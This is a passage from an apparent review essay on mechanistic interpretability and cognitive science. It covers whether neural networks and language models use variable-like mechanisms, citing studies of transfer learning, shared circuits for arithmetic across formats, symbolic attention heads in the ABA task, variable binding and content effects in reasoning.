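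Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters tried the test on 100 small networks in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system’s algorithm*. They trained each network on 2x + 2 and then measured how fast it learned six pairs of new calculations, such as 4x + 2 and 4x + 4, or 8x + 2 and 8x + 8. They required a network to show the same preference in at least five of the six pairs. By this standard, 13 networks doubled first, 54 added first, and 33 fitted neither description. If a coin flip had decided the preference in each pair, about 22 networks would have met the standard, rather than 67.

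The preferences are therefore real, but they may not reflect the two methods. The six pairs are so similar that anything making a network faster at 4x + 4 would probably make it faster at 8x + 8 too. The second calculation in each pair is also an exact multiple of 2x + 2, so a network could produce it by scaling its last layer, regardless of how it had computed 2x + 2. This might explain why so many networks seemed to add first.

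Standard analyses could hardly distinguish the two groups. Probes found both 2x and x + 1 in every layer, as expected, since both are simple functions of the input. Networks in the same group didn't have more similar activations than networks in different groups, and their weights were only slightly more similar. Accuracy didn't distinguish the groups either, even on numbers far outside the training range.

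### Joint and separate detectors in vision

In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) found a similar pattern with images. They trained convolutional networks to sort ellipses that varied in area, colour and circularity. Judging by how they transferred to new tasks, some networks had separate detectors for area and circularity, while others had a joint detector. Standard analyses of the networks' activations and weights did not show the difference.

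The test in their longer paper used squares, circles, ellipses and capsules. For each of 60 networks, they divided the shapes into two groups of two. The correct label depended on the shape's group, size and brightness, and on the brightness of the background. If squares and circles were in the same group, a network could learn one joint detector that responded to both without distinguishing them, or a separate detector for each.

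Both kinds of network can do the original task. But suppose new labels group squares with ellipses and circles with capsules. A network with separate detectors only has to regroup their outputs, whereas a network with joint detectors must first learn to distinguish squares from circles. Morrison and colleagues compared how fast each network learned new groupings with how fast it learned other changes, such as reversing the effect of the background. They classified 29 networks as having joint detectors and 24 as having separate ones. In a test with three-dimensional shapes, they classified 20 as joint and 36 as separate.

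Since the standard analyses found no clear difference, no independent evidence confirms these classifications. Transfer may reveal parts that the other methods miss, or it may measure something else about how the networks learn. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a case in which the two approaches conflict. They built a tiny network by hand whose parts clearly doubled first and then added 2. With ordinary training, it learned 4x + 2 faster, as expected. With a training rule that also pulled its weights closer together, the same network learned 4x + 4 faster.

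Morrison proposes to define the algorithm a network implements by how fast the network learns other tasks, so he accepts that the algorithm can depend on how the network learns. That definition might help to predict learning, but it doesn't suit the question of whether a network reasons with symbols, because changing how someone will later train a network doesn't change how it works out an answer now. For this question, learning speed seems better as evidence about a network's parts than as the definition of having those parts. To find out how good that evidence is, researchers could build many networks that use known methods, as Mondorf and colleagues did when they compiled programs into transformer weights, and check how often the speed of learning other tasks identifies the right method.

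### A memory shared by several tasks

Transfer is easier to interpret when researchers can also find the part. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks like those that neuroscientists give to animals. In most of them, the network received a direction on a circle and had to respond with a direction of its own. A separate input told it which task to do. Four of the tasks combine two choices:

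| Task | Stimulus before the response | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| DelayPro | Stays on | Same direction |
| DelayAnti | Stays on | Opposite direction |
| MemoryPro | Disappears | Same direction |
| MemoryAnti | Disappears | Opposite direction |

To see how a network remembered a direction, Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. In the memory tasks, they found a ring of fixed points, each corresponding to a direction. Like a marble in a circular groove, the network's activity stays wherever it is placed on the ring and returns to the ring after a small push away from it. When the stimulus disappeared, the activity settled near the correct position on the ring and stayed there until it was time to respond.

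The ring is a dynamical motif, a recurring pattern of change in a network's activity that performs a particular computation. Other motifs included a boundary between two categories and a rotation that let the remembered direction reach the output. The ring also resembles a variable, "the direction to remember", whose value is the position of the activity on the ring. However, the networks had trained on directions all around the circle, so there was no new value to test it with.

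Driscoll and colleagues checked whether two tasks used the same motif by changing one task's input into the other's in steps of 5%. They counted the motif as shared if the fixed points moved smoothly from one arrangement to the other. Several tasks that involved remembering a direction shared one ring. The relevant fixed point jumped between DelayAnti and another task that required an immediate response in the same direction. The researchers note that a jump doesn't prove that two motifs are separate, because the fixed points might have moved smoothly along a different path between the inputs.

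Driscoll and colleagues made their networks nearly ten times larger and removed the noise, but the networks still shared motifs, so they weren't sharing just to save space. Csordás and colleagues' feedforward network, however, seemed to learn addition twice. This may be because its two sums had separate outputs, whereas Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks all used the same outputs, so a shared memory was already connected to the right ones.

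Driscoll and colleagues also disabled groups of units that were active in similar phases of different tasks. Disabling the group for delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, this hardly changed the fixed points while the stimulus was on, but the remembered direction barely reached the output when the network should have responded. Disabling the group for opposite responses disrupted MemoryAnti but had little effect on MemoryPro. The boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, and for two kinds of memory the researchers had to disable two neighbouring groups together.

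### Learning a new task from old parts

MemoryAnti makes a good transfer task because it combines the opposite response, as in DelayAnti, with memory, as in MemoryPro. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on other tasks, then froze every weight except those that carried the new task's signal into the network. The networks could therefore learn MemoryAnti only by changing how this signal affected their existing units.

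| Earlier training | Learning MemoryAnti |
|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | About as fast |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Slow and variable |
| None | Very slow, or failed |

The two middle rows give the most informative comparison. Both groups of networks had trained on two tasks and learned to remember a direction, but only one had learned to respond in the opposite direction. That group learned the new task faster, and its fixed points showed that it was reusing both motifs. The last row is weaker evidence, because a network with random frozen weights would probably struggle with almost any task.

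Networks trained on DelayPro and MemoryPro still learned MemoryAnti eventually. They reused the memory ring but developed a new motif for the opposite response, even though they could change only one set of input weights. Success on a new task therefore doesn't show that a network already had all the necessary parts. Researchers also need to look at how quickly it learned the task or at its internal activity.

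Driscoll and colleagues held out each of the 15 tasks in turn and found that earlier training sped up the start of learning on nearly all of them. But two tasks that involved matching a pair of directions had motifs of their own, and networks with frozen weights never learned them as well as networks that could change all their weights. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) found a similar mixture in networks trained on five choice tasks. The networks used largely overlapping patterns of activity for four tasks and a nearly separate pattern for the fifth, in which the options came one after another.

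### Shared parts in the brain

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for this kind of reuse in two monkeys. The monkeys saw coloured shapes and answered by looking towards one of four targets, which formed two diagonal pairs:

| Task | Property to judge | Pair of targets |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
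| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 combines the judgement from C2 with the responses from S1, much as MemoryAnti combines parts of two other tasks. The researchers changed the task without signalling which one came next, so the monkeys had to work it out from their rewards.

Tafazoli and colleagues recorded neurons in five brain regions while the monkeys worked. They trained classifiers to decode an object's colour from the combined activity of many neurons. Such a classifier picks out a subspace, a set of activity patterns that carries a particular kind of information. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, a classifier trained on C2 could also decode colour during C1. It could not have relied on the planned eye movement, because red and green required different movements in the two tasks. A classifier for eye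 movements likewise carried over between S1 and C1.

Activity in these subspaces followed the order the task required. During C1, the strength of the colour signal on each trial predicted the later signal for a movement along the C1 pair of targets, but not along the C2 pair. The shared colour signal also became slightly clearer as the monkeys discovered that they should judge colour, with the classifier's accuracy rising from 64% to 69%.

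All five brain regions used shared patterns for the response, but for colour the sharing was weaker and later in three regions and absent in a fourth, the striatum. Shared patterns may help learning carry over, while separate patterns may keep tasks from interfering with each other.

This is good evidence that monkeys reuse representations, but it isn't a transfer experiment. The monkeys had trained for three and five years, and the recordings began only when they were switching reliably between tasks. Tafazoli and colleagues leave open whether sharing representations makes new tasks easier to learn. They also didn't disable the colour subspace to see whether performance on both colour tasks dropped, which is the kind of test Driscoll and colleagues could run in their networks.

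The review *Cognitive Control* reports that people can follow a new combination of familiar rules correctly on the first attempt. Classifiers trained on brain scans from the lateral prefrontal cortex during familiar combinations also work on scans from new ones. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) reports that animals tended to perform better when subspaces in the medial prefrontal cortex overlapped more, though this was not true of the parietal region the researchers also recorded.

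### The same sums in digits and words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, looked for a similar connection in language models. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 arithmetic problems in digits and in words from three languages. The problems involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers, each with two or three digits. Every prompt included one solved example in the same format.

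| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | – |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 |

De Varda and colleagues say that people switch between formats effortlessly, and give 2 + 5 as an example, but their study didn't test people. The claim seems right for 2 + 5, though many people would struggle to add three three-digit numbers written as words if they had no pencil and paper.

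To find the circuit for each format, the researchers did the following:

1. They ran the model on a problem such as 44 + 22 and on the same problem with the sign changed, 44 − 22, and recorded both answers.
2. They measured how much more strongly the model preferred the first answer to the second when it read the original problem.
3. They estimated how much each unit contributed to that difference, using an approximation to activation patching.
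4. They averaged these contributions over all the problems in a format and kept the top 1% of units.

The units were the neurons inside the feedforward blocks, measured at the last position of the prompt. The method uses the model's own answers, right or wrong. If it used the correct answers in Italian, it would find the units that favoured an answer the model hardly ever gave.

Overlap is again the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 units each and share 25, they contain 175 different units, so their overlap is 25/175, or about 0.14, close to the English figure. If each circuit were a random 1% of 10,000 units, they would share one unit on average, and their overlap would be about 1/199, or 0.005. The English overlap is therefore nearly 30 times the chance level, and the Italian overlap about 14 times. Still, about three quarters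 of the units in the English circuit are not in the digit circuit.

Random circuits are a weak baseline because many circuits in language models aren't specific to their task. The circuit for an unrelated task would be a better comparison.

### Whether overlap predicts success

In every model, overlap was highest in English and lowest in Italian, the same order as accuracy. This is weak evidence that one depends on the other, because the models have probably read far more English than Spanish or Italian, which could have raised both separately.

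Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, although the Italian figure was not statistically significant. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 13 models. The true Spanish correlation, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.86. Larger models might have both more overlap and better arithmetic without one causing the other.

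Comparing problems within one model and one language avoids these objections. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the contributions of the units in the digit circuit. This total, which they call the loading, was significantly higher for correct answers in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. Its median correlations with correctness were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively.

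The researchers then checked the approximation with real activation patching. They ran each model on the problem with the changed sign, but gave the digit circuit its activations from the original problem. When patching restored more of the original preference, the model was usually more likely to have solved the problem. Patching random units from the same layers predicted success much less well.

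Easier problems may produce both a higher loading and more correct answers, which could also explain the correlation. Comparing only problems with the same number of terms and digits would help to rule this out. Another experiment could strengthen the digit circuit's involvement in problems the model gets wrong. Merullo and colleagues raised GPT-2's accuracy on the colour task by changing where certain heads attended, which is more direct evidence than a correlation.

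The digit circuit may have been useful only because the models were good at digits. To test this, de Varda and colleagues selected problems so that Llama 3.1 8B answered 80% correctly in each format. Circuits found in any one format then predicted success in all the others, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. This suggests that the formats share some mechanisms and that digits are not a special case.

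A circuit found only from digit problems that the model got wrong did not predict success in the word formats. That fits the idea that the useful circuit is the one that produces correct answers. But the researchers used 400 wrong answers and 1,600 right ones, so the circuit from the wrong answers may have been a noisier estimate. They could check this by finding a circuit from only 400 right answers.

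### Why failure is easier to predict

The models almost always got the answer wrong when the digit circuit contributed little. They did better when it contributed more, but still made many mistakes. Using the digit circuit therefore seems close to necessary for a correct answer in words, but it isn't sufficient. A model might misread a number before the circuit runs, or make an error afterwards when it writes the answer.

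A low loading adds much less information when predicting failure in Italian than in English, because failure is more common in Italian. At the median Italian accuracy of 6.8%, guessing that every answer is wrong would be correct about 93% of the time, without looking inside the model. The same guess in English would be correct only about 64% of the time.

De Varda and colleagues also compared the circuit with simpler ways of predicting mistakes in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained two probes to predict from the model's activations whether it would solve a digit problem correctly, then applied them to the word problems. The circuit predicted mistakes at least as well as both probes in every language, without using any labels for which answers were right.

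Answer entropy was a stronger alternative predictor of correctness. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens just before it answers, so a high value means the model is uncertain. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness the researchers attributed to each measure when they used all the predictors together.

| Format | Digit circuit | Answer entropy |
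|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Answer entropy predicts mistakes better than the circuit does and is easier to calculate. The circuit still improved the predictions in all three languages, so it contains some information that the model's uncertainty doesn't. It also gives evidence about whether the model solves the problem the same way in each format, which entropy cannot show.

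De Varda and colleagues stress that they identified which units two formats share but did not determine what those units compute. The shared units might add column by column, retrieve memorised sums, or estimate the rough size of the answer. They might also do different things in different formats.

In a transfer experiment, researchers could teach a model a made-up operation using only digits, such as adding two numbers and then adding 1, then test it on the same operation in Italian words. They would need problems whose ordinary sums the model already gets right in Italian, so that trouble with the language couldn't explain a failure. If the training also changed the model's answers in words, and disabling the shared units removed the new skill in both formats, that would be much better evidence that the two formats use the same procedure.

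## Attention heads that handle tokens as variables

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested each step of a specific proposal about what certain attention heads compute. De Varda and colleagues didn't do this for their arithmetic circuits. Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 70B sequences that followed an ABA or ABB pattern, made of randomly chosen tokens such as "iac", "ptest" and "ixe". Each prompt contained two complete sequences and the first two tokens of a third, which the model completed correctly 95% of the time. Knowing which words usually go together wouldn't help with random tokens, so the model had to use the pattern.

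### Three kinds of head

An attention head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value, from the activations at each position. The query and key determine how much one position attends to another, and the value is the information that the head copies. A head can therefore compare one thing and copy another, and the proposal depends on this.

Take the prompt "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe". Yang and colleagues propose that the model completes it in three stages:

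1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last syllable of each complete sequence with the syllables before it. The second "ga" matches the first, so the heads copy the position of the first "ga" within its sequence, but not the syllable itself. The second "ga" now carries the label "first item".
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads collect these labels at the end of the prompt and predict that the next syllable will also be the "first item".
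3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the first item of the unfinished sequence and copy it, giving "wo".

With ABB examples, the label would be "second item" and the model would fetch "fe". The first two stages pass on a role without its value, so they would work for any syllables. The third stage works only if the model has already bound "first item" to "wo". Yang and colleagues assume it does this by adding a marker for the role to the activations at the position of "wo", as earlier research on binding suggested.

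### One token in two roles

To look for the first two kinds of head, Yang and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts like these:

ABA: ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe → wo

ABB: ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo → wo

Both prompts have the same answer, and their complete sequences end in the same syllables, "ga" and "li". Only the roles differ, because "ga" repeats the first item in one prompt and the second item in the other. Suppose an experimenter copies a head's activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries syllables, the model's answer should stay the same. If it carries roles, the model should now repeat the second item of "wo fe" and answer "fe". Neither prompt has "fe" as its answer, so the head can't have simply copied it from the other prompt's answer.

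Retrieval heads need a different pair, in which the rule stays the same and the last two syllables change places:

ABA: ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe → wo

ABA: ga ti ga, li na li, fe wo → fe

Here, a head that carries the fetched syllable should change the answer to "fe", while a head that carries only the role should have no effect.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect with logits, the raw numbers that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities:

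preference = logit of "fe" − logit of "wo"

score = preference after patching − preference before patching

If patching moves the preference from −4 to +3, the score is 3 − (−4) = 7. Before patching, "wo" is about 55 (e⁴) times as probable as "fe", and afterwards "fe" is about 20 (e³) times as probable as "wo".

A score can be positive even when the model's answer stays the same. If the preference moves from −4 to −1, the score is 3 but the model still answers "wo". The highest scores for single heads in Llama-3.1 70B were about 0.5 for symbol abstraction heads and about 1 for the other two kinds. A score of 1 means the odds of the other answer were multiplied by about 2.7, which is too little to overturn a strong preference. The model therefore presumably relies on many heads together.

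Still, the effects appeared where the proposal predicted. Patching between prompts with different rules had an effect in early layers at the last token of each complete sequence, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patching between prompts with different tokens had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues kept only heads whose scores were statistically significant after correcting for testing all 5,120 heads in the model.

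### Attention, similarity and ablation

Yang and colleagues then checked where the selected heads attend. The results largely matched the proposal:

| Kind of head | Attends from | In ABA prompts, to | In ABB prompts, to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Last item of each complete sequence | First item of that sequence | Second item of that sequence |
| Symbolic induction | End of the prompt | Last items of the complete sequences | Last items of the complete sequences |
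| Retrieval | End of the prompt | First item of the unfinished sequence | Second item of the unfinished sequence |

They also compared each head's outputs across many prompts. A head that represents roles should produce similar outputs whenever the role is the same, even if the tokens differ, while a head that represents tokens should do so whenever the token is the same. The table shows how well the observed similarities correlated with each prediction.

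| Kind of head | Correlation with roles | Correlation with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The abstraction heads mostly represent roles but retain some information about the tokens, so Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the heads' outputs whether a sequence was ABA or ABB, and tested it on sequences made of entirely different tokens. The classifier was right more than 98% of the time for both abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of each output must therefore represent the pattern in the same way for different tokens, though a classifier can't show that the model uses that part.

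A further test suggests that the symbolic induction heads work more simply than their name implies. The heads might select where to attend using the order of the variables or each item's position within its sequence. Both mechanisms predict the same results for ABA and ABB, so Yang and colleagues used four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB. The keys correlated at 0.73 with position and only 0.29 with the previous variable, and the queries also correlated more strongly with position. The heads seem to find the last item by its position in the sequence, then copy the role stored there.

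In their ablations, Yang and colleagues disabled the heads of each kind one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost every head in the model to get the same drop.

These ablations covered only the ABA and ABB task. Removing components can ruin a task just because almost every task needs them, as Li and Subramani's circuits showed. The patching results make this less likely here, since patching a component that merely keeps the model working should not turn "wo" into "fe". The heads' outputs also matched the roles less well when the model made a mistake. The correlation fell from 0.63 on correct answers to 0.49 on errors for symbolic induction heads, but only from 0.52 to 0.47 for abstraction heads.

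### Other models and other tasks

The same analysis on 12 more models gave similar results, except in the GPT-2 family. All nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families completed the patterns almost perfectly after ten examples and had heads of all three kinds. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had symbolic induction and retrieval heads, but hardly any abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

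This fits the idea that the task requires abstraction heads, but GPT-2 is older and differs from the other models in many ways. Size alone may not explain the difference, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 has only slightly more. The later stages may also be replaceable. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found abstraction heads in small transformers they trained on the task from scratch, but those networks applied the rule differently.

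Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two kinds of analogy. In letter puzzles, "i j k" might become "i j l", and the model had to change "w x y" in the same way. In word puzzles, the two words in each pair were either synonyms, such as "lazy" and "idle", or antonyms, such as "energetic" and "idle". Using patching, they again found early, middle and late stages.

However, the heads often differed between tasks. The scores of abstraction heads correlated at only 0.20 between the letter puzzles and the ABA task, and at 0.08 between the word puzzles and either of the others. Within the word puzzles, the scores of symbolic induction heads for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. A general symbol system would presumably reuse more of its parts. These results show a similar sequence of stages across tasks,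 a weaker kind of similarity than the reuse that Merullo and colleagues found.

The last stage also works differently in these puzzles. In the ABA task, the model can finish by copying the answer from the prompt. In the letter puzzles, the model seems to fetch "y" and then turn it into "z" in later feedforward blocks. In the word puzzles, the answer to "energetic" isn't in the prompt, so "retrieval" must mean something other than copying a token from there.

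### Patching in a rule from other tokens

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026), a workshop paper, repeats the analysis on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. It measures whether patching changes the model's answers, which is easier to interpret than a shift in logits.

Gemma completed only 17% of ABA sequences correctly after one example, but 99% after ten. Wessel found much the same leading heads at both stages, with effects up to eight times as strong after ten examples. She then copied these heads' activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one or none:

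| Heads patched in Gemma | Correct ABA answers, one example | Correct ABA answers, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 1% |
| Retrieval heads only | 67% | 18% |
| All the kinds available | 88% | 56% |

A prompt with no examples contains no complete sequence, so it has no abstraction heads to patch. A prompt like "wo fe" also doesn't indicate a rule by itself. The same prompt tended to produce "wo" after patching from ABA examples and "fe" after patching from ABB examples, so the patched activations determined the answer.

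These prompts shared tokens with the prompts that supplied the activations, so the retrieval heads could have carried over the answer itself. The retrieval heads' 67% suggests that this explains much of the improvement with one example. Wessel's stronger evidence comes from patching only the symbolic induction heads, using activations from prompts with completely different tokens. In Llama, this raised accuracy on ABA with one example from 60% to 83%, the same as when the prompts shared tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, patching between prompts with different tokens had only about 69% and 52% of the effect of patching between prompts with the same tokens.

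This is a good test of whether the heads carry a rule over variables. The links solver would fail it, because a link from "ga" to "ga" doesn't help with a prompt that lacks "ga". In Llama, whatever the heads carry seems to apply equally well to new tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, part of it seems to depend on the particular tokens, which is consistent with the traces Yang and colleagues found.

All these tokens appeared in the models' training data, so this still isn't the strictest version of the ABA test. A model could have learned to copy each token in its vocabulary separately. That would explain how the last step handles so many tokens, but not how it selects between the first token and the second. That selection requires the signal from the earlier heads to generalize across tokens.

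### A variable or a label for the rule

The meaning of the signal is less certain. In these experiments, the last token repeats the first item whenever the rule is ABA and the second whenever it is ABB. A head that represents "this is the first item" therefore behaves exactly like one that represents "this is an ABA sequence". Yang and colleagues describe their classifier in one place as predicting the rule and in another as decoding the variable, and both descriptions are accurate.

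Their comparison with known kinds of head makes the second reading more plausible. Ordinary induction heads look for an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever came after it, as Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task required. Their scores had almost no correlation with those of symbolic induction heads (0.11). But symbolic induction heads overlapped heavily with the heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86. A function vector is a pattern of activation that summarises a task from its examples. (The first version of the paper gave correlations of 0.13 and 0.82.)

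Wessel tested this connection by making one function vector for each rule and adding it to Gemma's activations on prompts without examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. With the symbolic induction heads disabled, accuracy with the vector was still 65% on ABA and 89% on ABB. With the retrieval heads disabled, it was only 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB. The vector, a fixed summary of the rule, can therefore largely replace the symbolic induction heads, as long as the retrieval heads can still fetch a token.

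Patterns with four items could test whether a head represents only the variable or the rule. AABA and ABBA are different rules, but both end by repeating the first item. If the head represents only the variable, its output at the last item should be the same for both. If it represents the rule, a classifier should be able to tell the two patterns apart from that output.

Both readings still involve variables. Even if the earlier heads only label the rule as ABA, the retrieval heads have to find whichever token comes first in the unfinished sequence, which means treating "first item" as a role that any token can fill. The case for a variable is therefore strongest at this final step, and weaker for a chain of operations over variables.

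### Variable binding in other networks

Completing an ABA sequence takes one copying step and only two roles. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used a task with more of both. They trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on short programs containing lines such as

b = 8, k = 3, q = b, z = q

To find the value of z, the network has to trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8, while ignoring k. The real programs had 16 such assignments and needed up to four steps.

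The network learned in three phases. At first it answered with an arbitrary digit and was right 12% of the time. It then learned to choose numbers from the first two lines, where the answer often was, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Finally it learned to follow the assignments and answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain of variable assignments, say from 8 to 5, and patched activations from the changed program into the network's run on the original. In most programs, the places where patching made the network answer 5 moved along the chain from one assignment to the next in successive layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the network reused it within a single calculation. They also found that separate parts of the activations represented numbers and variable names. Swapping only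 the part for numbers changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, compared with 87% for names.

This is better evidence of binding than a high score alone, because the experiments changed values and names independently of each other. But the network was trained on all 26 letters and ten digits, so, like Lake and Baroni's network, it never had to bind a new symbol. It also follows each step of a chain in a later layer, so its 12 layers limit how long a chain it can trace.

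The fully trained network also kept the old shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it often still sent that number straight to the end in an early layer. It followed the chain when the shortcut would fail. A network can therefore have a mechanism for variables but not use it on easy problems, so whether a test finds the mechanism may depend on which problems the experimenter chooses.

Large language models also seem to bind information in more than one way. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), studies often find that models track things by their order. If box A contains an apple and box B a banana, a model can find the contents of box B by matching the second box with the second fruit. "Second" is a variable here, much like "first item" in the ABA task, because it doesn't depend on the names of the boxes or fruits.

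However, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) explains models' answers with a mixture of mechanisms. One uses order, and another uses the identity of the thing asked about, so a question about jam leads to the box bound to jam. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also separates signals for order from signals for identity. Using identity isn't necessarily less symbolic, since a computer program also looks up a value by its variable's name. But the mixture makes it unlikely that one set of heads handles all binding.

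Experiments on binding also tend to be simple. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies how models update a binding when boxes exchange their contents, but with only one exchange per problem. It also says that its circuits may leave out backup components. People following a story have to keep track of many changes, and the same circuits may not be enough for that.

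### Errors that depend on content

The traces of token identity in the attention heads that Yang and colleagues describe may be related to content effects, a well-known kind of human error in which an argument's subject matter changes how well someone judges its form. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" seems valid because the conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Replacing "roses" with "dogs" makes the mistake obvious without changing the form.

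The Wason selection task shows a similar effect. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the A and the 7, but many people choose the A and the 4. They do better on a problem with the same logical form, in which the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18 and they must decide which to check of a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old.

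*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people with language models on three kinds of problem. Both answered simple inferences fairly reliably, and content had only a modest influence. On arguments like the one about roses, believable conclusions misled both. On the Wason task, both did better with a realistic rule than with an arbitrary one. The models it tested are now old, but *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes later studies with similar results, including a 2025 study that found content effects across several rules of propositional logic.

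Yang and colleagues suggest investigating whether imperfectly abstract variables cause these errors in models, and whether the brain uses similar mechanisms. Their own experiments can't test the first idea, because they use random tokens like "ixe", none of which is more believable than another. A model could also have perfectly abstract variables and still make these errors if another part of it overrode them in favour of familiar continuations. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly explained human errors by separating what people know from other influences on what they do.

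An experimenter could test the two explanations by using meaningful words in the ABA task. After several ABA examples, the prompt "Monday Tuesday" should lead to "Monday", but the model might answer "Wednesday" because it is the next day. The experimenter would remove the part of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads' outputs that varies with the tokens and keep the part that indicates the role. If the model then answered "Wednesday" less often, the traces of the tokens in those outputs contributed to the mistakes. If it made the same mistakes, they would probably come from elsewhere in the model.

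Similar errors in people and models would be only weak evidence that both use approximate symbols. A system without variables that judged arguments only by their resemblance to familiar ones would probably make many of the same mistakes.

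## Networks that give the same answers by different means

Marcus and colleagues' argument for rules over variables relied partly on a recurrent network that learned nothing about syllables absent from its training data. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, blame such failures on the way researchers had coded the inputs. In the older simulations, each item or property had its own input unit, set to 1 when it was present and 0 otherwise. Training never changes the weights from a unit that is always 0, so it can't prepare the network for a new syllable that uses that unit. Representing every syllable as a list of numbers over the same units avoids this problem, because training then adjusts all the weights that a new syllable will use.

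With this coding, a few fixed weights can test whether any two items are the same. For items a and b made of two numbers each, Geiger and colleagues give weights that calculate

difference = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|

If both items are (0.3, 0.8), the difference is 0. If the second is instead (0.5, 0.1), the difference is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. Identical items always give 0, even if they were not in the network's training data.

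Geiger and colleagues then trained networks on examples and tested them on items not used in training. In the hardest task, the networks had to judge whether two pairs were alike. "Ga ga" and "li li" are alike because each pair repeats a syllable, and "ga ti" and "li na" are alike because neither does.

| Task | Training needed for good performance |
|---|---|
| Are two items the same? | Over 1,000 examples |
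| Produce ABA sequences | Tens of thousands of presentations of 380 sequences |
| Are two pairs alike? | Over 20,000 examples |
| Are two pairs alike, after learning the first task | Under 2,000 further examples |

In the last row, the network did better than chance before it was given any examples of the new task. However, the researchers had connected three copies of the first network by hand, so it didn't have to learn that the task had three steps. These results also come from the best settings they found. The infants in the original syllable study heard only 48 sequences, far fewer than the network needed.

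Geiger and colleagues call their networks non-symbolic because nobody built an operation for equality into them. But the calculation above is the same whichever items are compared, so "first item" and "second item" function as variables in it. Geiger and colleagues recognise that a defender of symbols could say the networks had learned symbols, and they consider the dispute increasingly terminological. The dispute is partly about terminology, but what the trained networks do is a factual question, and their accuracy isn't enough to answer it.

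### What a pass leaves open

*Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) describes the usual argument that a network has learned a symbolic rule because it succeeds at a task the rule describes. This conclusion follows only if a network without the rule would fail at the task, and Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues found that researchers had little evidence for this.

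A network might recognise repeated tokens without a general rule. Suppose a network was trained on the token (0, 1) and is then given a new token, (1, 0). If it has learned to match 0 with 0 and 1 with 1, it could match the new token with itself, because both tokens consist of 0s and 1s. Using new syllables in the ABA task therefore rules out stored links between whole syllables, but not links between the smaller components that represent them.

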